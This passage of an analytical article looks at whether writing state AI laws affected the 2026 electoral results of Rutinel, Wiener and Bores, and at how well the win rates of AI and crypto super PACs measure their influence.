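| Colorado's 5th District | Republican by 13.8 | Democrat by 5.1 | 18.9 points |

Rutinel did about four points better than Colorado's Democrats as a whole and about one point worse than Democrats nationally. Neither gap is large enough to be strong evidence that his AI record helped or hurt him, and the two comparisons suggest opposite answers. National totals also include districts where one party had no candidate, so a one-point difference means very little.

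Colorado's 5th District, around Colorado Springs, is a useful comparison because Republicans also held it. Democrat Jessica Killin, who had never written an AI law, unseated Jeff Crank there with a larger swing than Rutinel's. The swing was smaller in four safe Democratic seats, at 9 to 14 points. Rutinel's swing fell between those and Killin's, as one might expect in a competitive district during a wave.

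Results in the seats that were as close as Evans's in 2024 support the same conclusion. Six Republicans won House races by less than two points that year, three of them in Pennsylvania and one each in Colorado, Iowa and Nebraska. Democrats won all six seats in 2026. Rutinel was the only one of the six winners who had written a broad state AI law, so writing one wasn't necessary to win such a seat, and it didn't prevent him from winning.

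The best benchmark for Rutinel's result would be how the 8th District voted for the Democrats running for statewide office, because the same people cast those votes on the same day. Nobody seems to have published that breakdown yet, and producing it means adding up precinct results because the district includes only parts of some counties. A large gap between Rutinel's vote and that of the Democratic candidate for governor would probably mean that something about him or his campaign helped or hurt him.

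The Cook Political Report's rating of the district is a rough substitute. Cook rates the 8th as exactly even, so a typical Democrat should have won it by about the party's national margin of 14.2 points. Rutinel won by 14.9, which gives no sign that Rutinel was unusually strong or weak. This method doesn't account for the candidates or any recent change in the district.

Even a clear gap would not show that the Colorado AI Act caused it, because everything else particular to the race would also affect the gap. The Democrats had the incumbent in 2024 and the Republicans had the incumbent in 2026, which should have made the seat harder for Rutinel to win. But many Latino voters had moved towards President Trump in 2024. If they moved back, a district that is about 40% Latino would have swung more than the rest of Colorado for reasons unrelated to AI.

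A gap of zero would not prove that the law had no effect, because a small gain from the law could have cancelled out a small loss from something else. Swings in the six Colorado districts compared here ranged from 9 to 19 points, so an effect of one or two points would be impossible to detect. The comparison does rule out, with reasonable confidence, a large effect from his AI record.

The other evidence from Colorado fits this. Forecasters had rated the district a toss-up before the primary, and the Cook analyst Erin Covey, quoted by Ballotpedia, placed it among the Democrats' ten best chances to gain a seat, so either Democrat would have started with a good chance. On election night, Barton explained the result to conservative readers under a headline about Rutinel's changes of position on meat and oil, not his support for regulating AI.

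### What each race can test

None of the contests was a good test of whether voters reward or punish a candidate for writing an AI law. A good test would need two similar candidates from the same party, one who wrote the law and one who wanted to repeal it, and voters who knew about the difference.

| Contest | Main opponent's position on AI rules | AI money for the law's author | AI money against him |
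|---|---|---|---|
| Bores, Democratic primary | Co-sponsored the same law | About $18 million | $8.2 million |
| Wiener, general election | Wanted to regulate AI and pause data centres | More than $3 million | None apparent |
| Rutinel, Democratic primary | Had opposed the Colorado AI Act | About $1 million | None apparent |
| Rutinel, general election | Had voted for a bill containing a ban on state AI laws | None known | None known |

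Colorado's general election gave voters the clearest choice on state AI laws, but neither candidate emphasized the difference. Most Democrats and Republicans also vote for their party's candidate regardless of the candidates' views on AI.

Rutinel's primary against Shannon Bird comes closer to a proper test, because both candidates were Democrats and Bird had opposed the law. Rutinel won by 30 points, so Democratic voters there did not regard his sponsorship as disqualifying, but AI came up so seldom that many may not have known the two had disagreed about the law.

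Wiener's win in San Francisco is more informative than Rutinel's result in one respect. Both finalists were Democrats, so the Democratic wave can't explain why he won. Wiener campaigned on SB 53, voters heard about it, and he won comfortably. This is fair evidence that writing a prominent AI safety law doesn't hurt a candidate in a very Democratic city where many voters work in the industry it regulates.

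It is much weaker evidence that the law helped him, given his other advantages and an opponent who also wanted to regulate AI.

Micah Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the New York primary can't test the effect of the act itself, but it offers some evidence on the difference between leading a bill and supporting it. Any advantage Bores gained with voters from leading the bill was not enough to overcome Lasher's local support and endorsements, but he came within four points, which would be surprising if leading it had been a serious burden.

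### Why win rates mislead

Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 congressional races, or 59%. Whether that is a success depends on how many of the 17 would have won anyway.

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White sorted the races by how competitive they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The 92% mostly reflected Fairshake's choice of races its candidates were already favoured to win.

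A better measure would compare the results with forecasts made before the group spent anything. If forecasters had given each of ten candidates an even chance, five wins would be an ordinary result, and eight would suggest that the group had either helped or chosen well. The comparison can't fully separate those two explanations, because a group with good private polling may spot likely winners before forecasters do.

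No comparable overall figure seems to exist for Leading the Future, but it too spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. It did poorly where it took more risk. The candidate it spent the most on in the general election, Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, lost. Stan also reports that the group's Republican arm, American Mission, spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, who ran for an open Republican seat in Montana that a Democrat won. Friedman lists some successes, including Bores's defeat, Democratic Representative Jared Moskowitz's re-election in Florida and Republican Byron Donalds's victory in that state's race for governor.

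A swing against Republicans distorts these records further. Both AI networks supported candidates from both parties, and *Fortune* found, in a tally of the closest races, that most Republicans backed by either network had lost. Public First's Republicans and Leading the Future's Republicans took opposite sides on AI regulation, so voters were rejecting Republicans, not consistently rewarding one side of that debate. A network that spent more of its money on Democrats would have had a better record regardless of its position on AI.

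*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, reports that two groups critical of the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. But Democrats beat 35 Republican members of the House on election night, so a group could have achieved a perfect record by choosing vulnerable Republicans. The record would be stronger evidence of the groups' influence if their targets had lost by more than similar Republicans whom the groups left alone.

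Friedman calls South Carolina the clearest test because Trump had won the state by 18 points. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat Graham there, is a paediatrician who campaigned on protecting children online and proposed a two-year moratorium on new data centres in the state. Graham lost a state that usually elects Republicans despite $4.8 million of AI money supporting him. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas, so the result doesn't show that the money or the data centres caused his defeat.

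White's totals can also give a misleading picture of AI money. In her early count, crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the crypto industry spent about $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate. That failed effort probably accounts for most of the money on the losing side, and Brown's dispute was with crypto.

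Crypto groups did better in primaries. By White's figures, they spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and run-offs, and $30.8 million of it went to winning efforts. Advertising can have more effect in a primary because party labels don't help voters choose and fewer people follow the campaign. The industry's poor results in November are therefore weak evidence of whether Leading the Future's attacks hurt Bores in June.

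### Separating the law from the money it attracted

Writing an AI law can affect a campaign in two ways. Voters may like or dislike the law, and people with a stake in AI policy may spend money because of it. Candidates care about the combined effect, but finding out what voters think of the law requires separating their reaction from the effect of the spending, which is impossible in Bores's race.

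Bot Mutiny reports that Bores told The Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He was probably right, but he was talking about public attention, not his own share of the vote, and that attention came more from the contest between the two networks than from anything in the RAISE Act.

The Colorado general election comes closest to a race in which a candidate had written an AI law but little AI money was spent. Neither large network is known to have taken part, and Rutinel's margin was about what an ordinary Democrat could have expected. That suggests a law has little effect on voters when nobody pays to tell them about it. But Colorado's law had never taken effect, so the result is weaker evidence about laws that people have seen in operation.

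In South Carolina, no one on the ballot had written a state AI law, and the candidate backed by AI money lost. Together, the South Carolina and Colorado results give no reason to think that writing an AI law or receiving a few million dollars of AI money could decide a general election in a year like 2026. Both might matter more in a year when the parties were evenly matched and one or two points could decide a seat.

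Known spending favoured the three candidates who wrote AI laws. Supporters spent about $22 million for them, and opponents spent a little over $8 million, all of it against Bores. The wider totals leaned the same way but were less lopsided. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, counts $44.4 million from super PACs that favoured AI safety or were critical of the industry, and $27.9 million from the other side. These totals weaken the claim that voters defended AI regulation against overwhelming industry spending.

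Not all of the $22 million is a net gain from writing the laws, because Bores attracted so much help partly in response to Leading the Future's attacks. Wiener and Rutinel seem to have received help without being attacked, but both would have had more money behind them than their Democratic opponents even without that help.

A survey experiment could measure the law's own effect more directly. Researchers could describe the same candidate to two randomly assigned groups of voters, mentioning the AI law to only one, and then show some voters in each group a super PAC advertisement. Among voters who didn't see the advertisement, the difference between the groups would measure the law's appeal. The advertisement's effect could be measured separately. Leading the Future and Public First both commissioned polls during Bores's race, but neither seems to have published an experiment of this kind.
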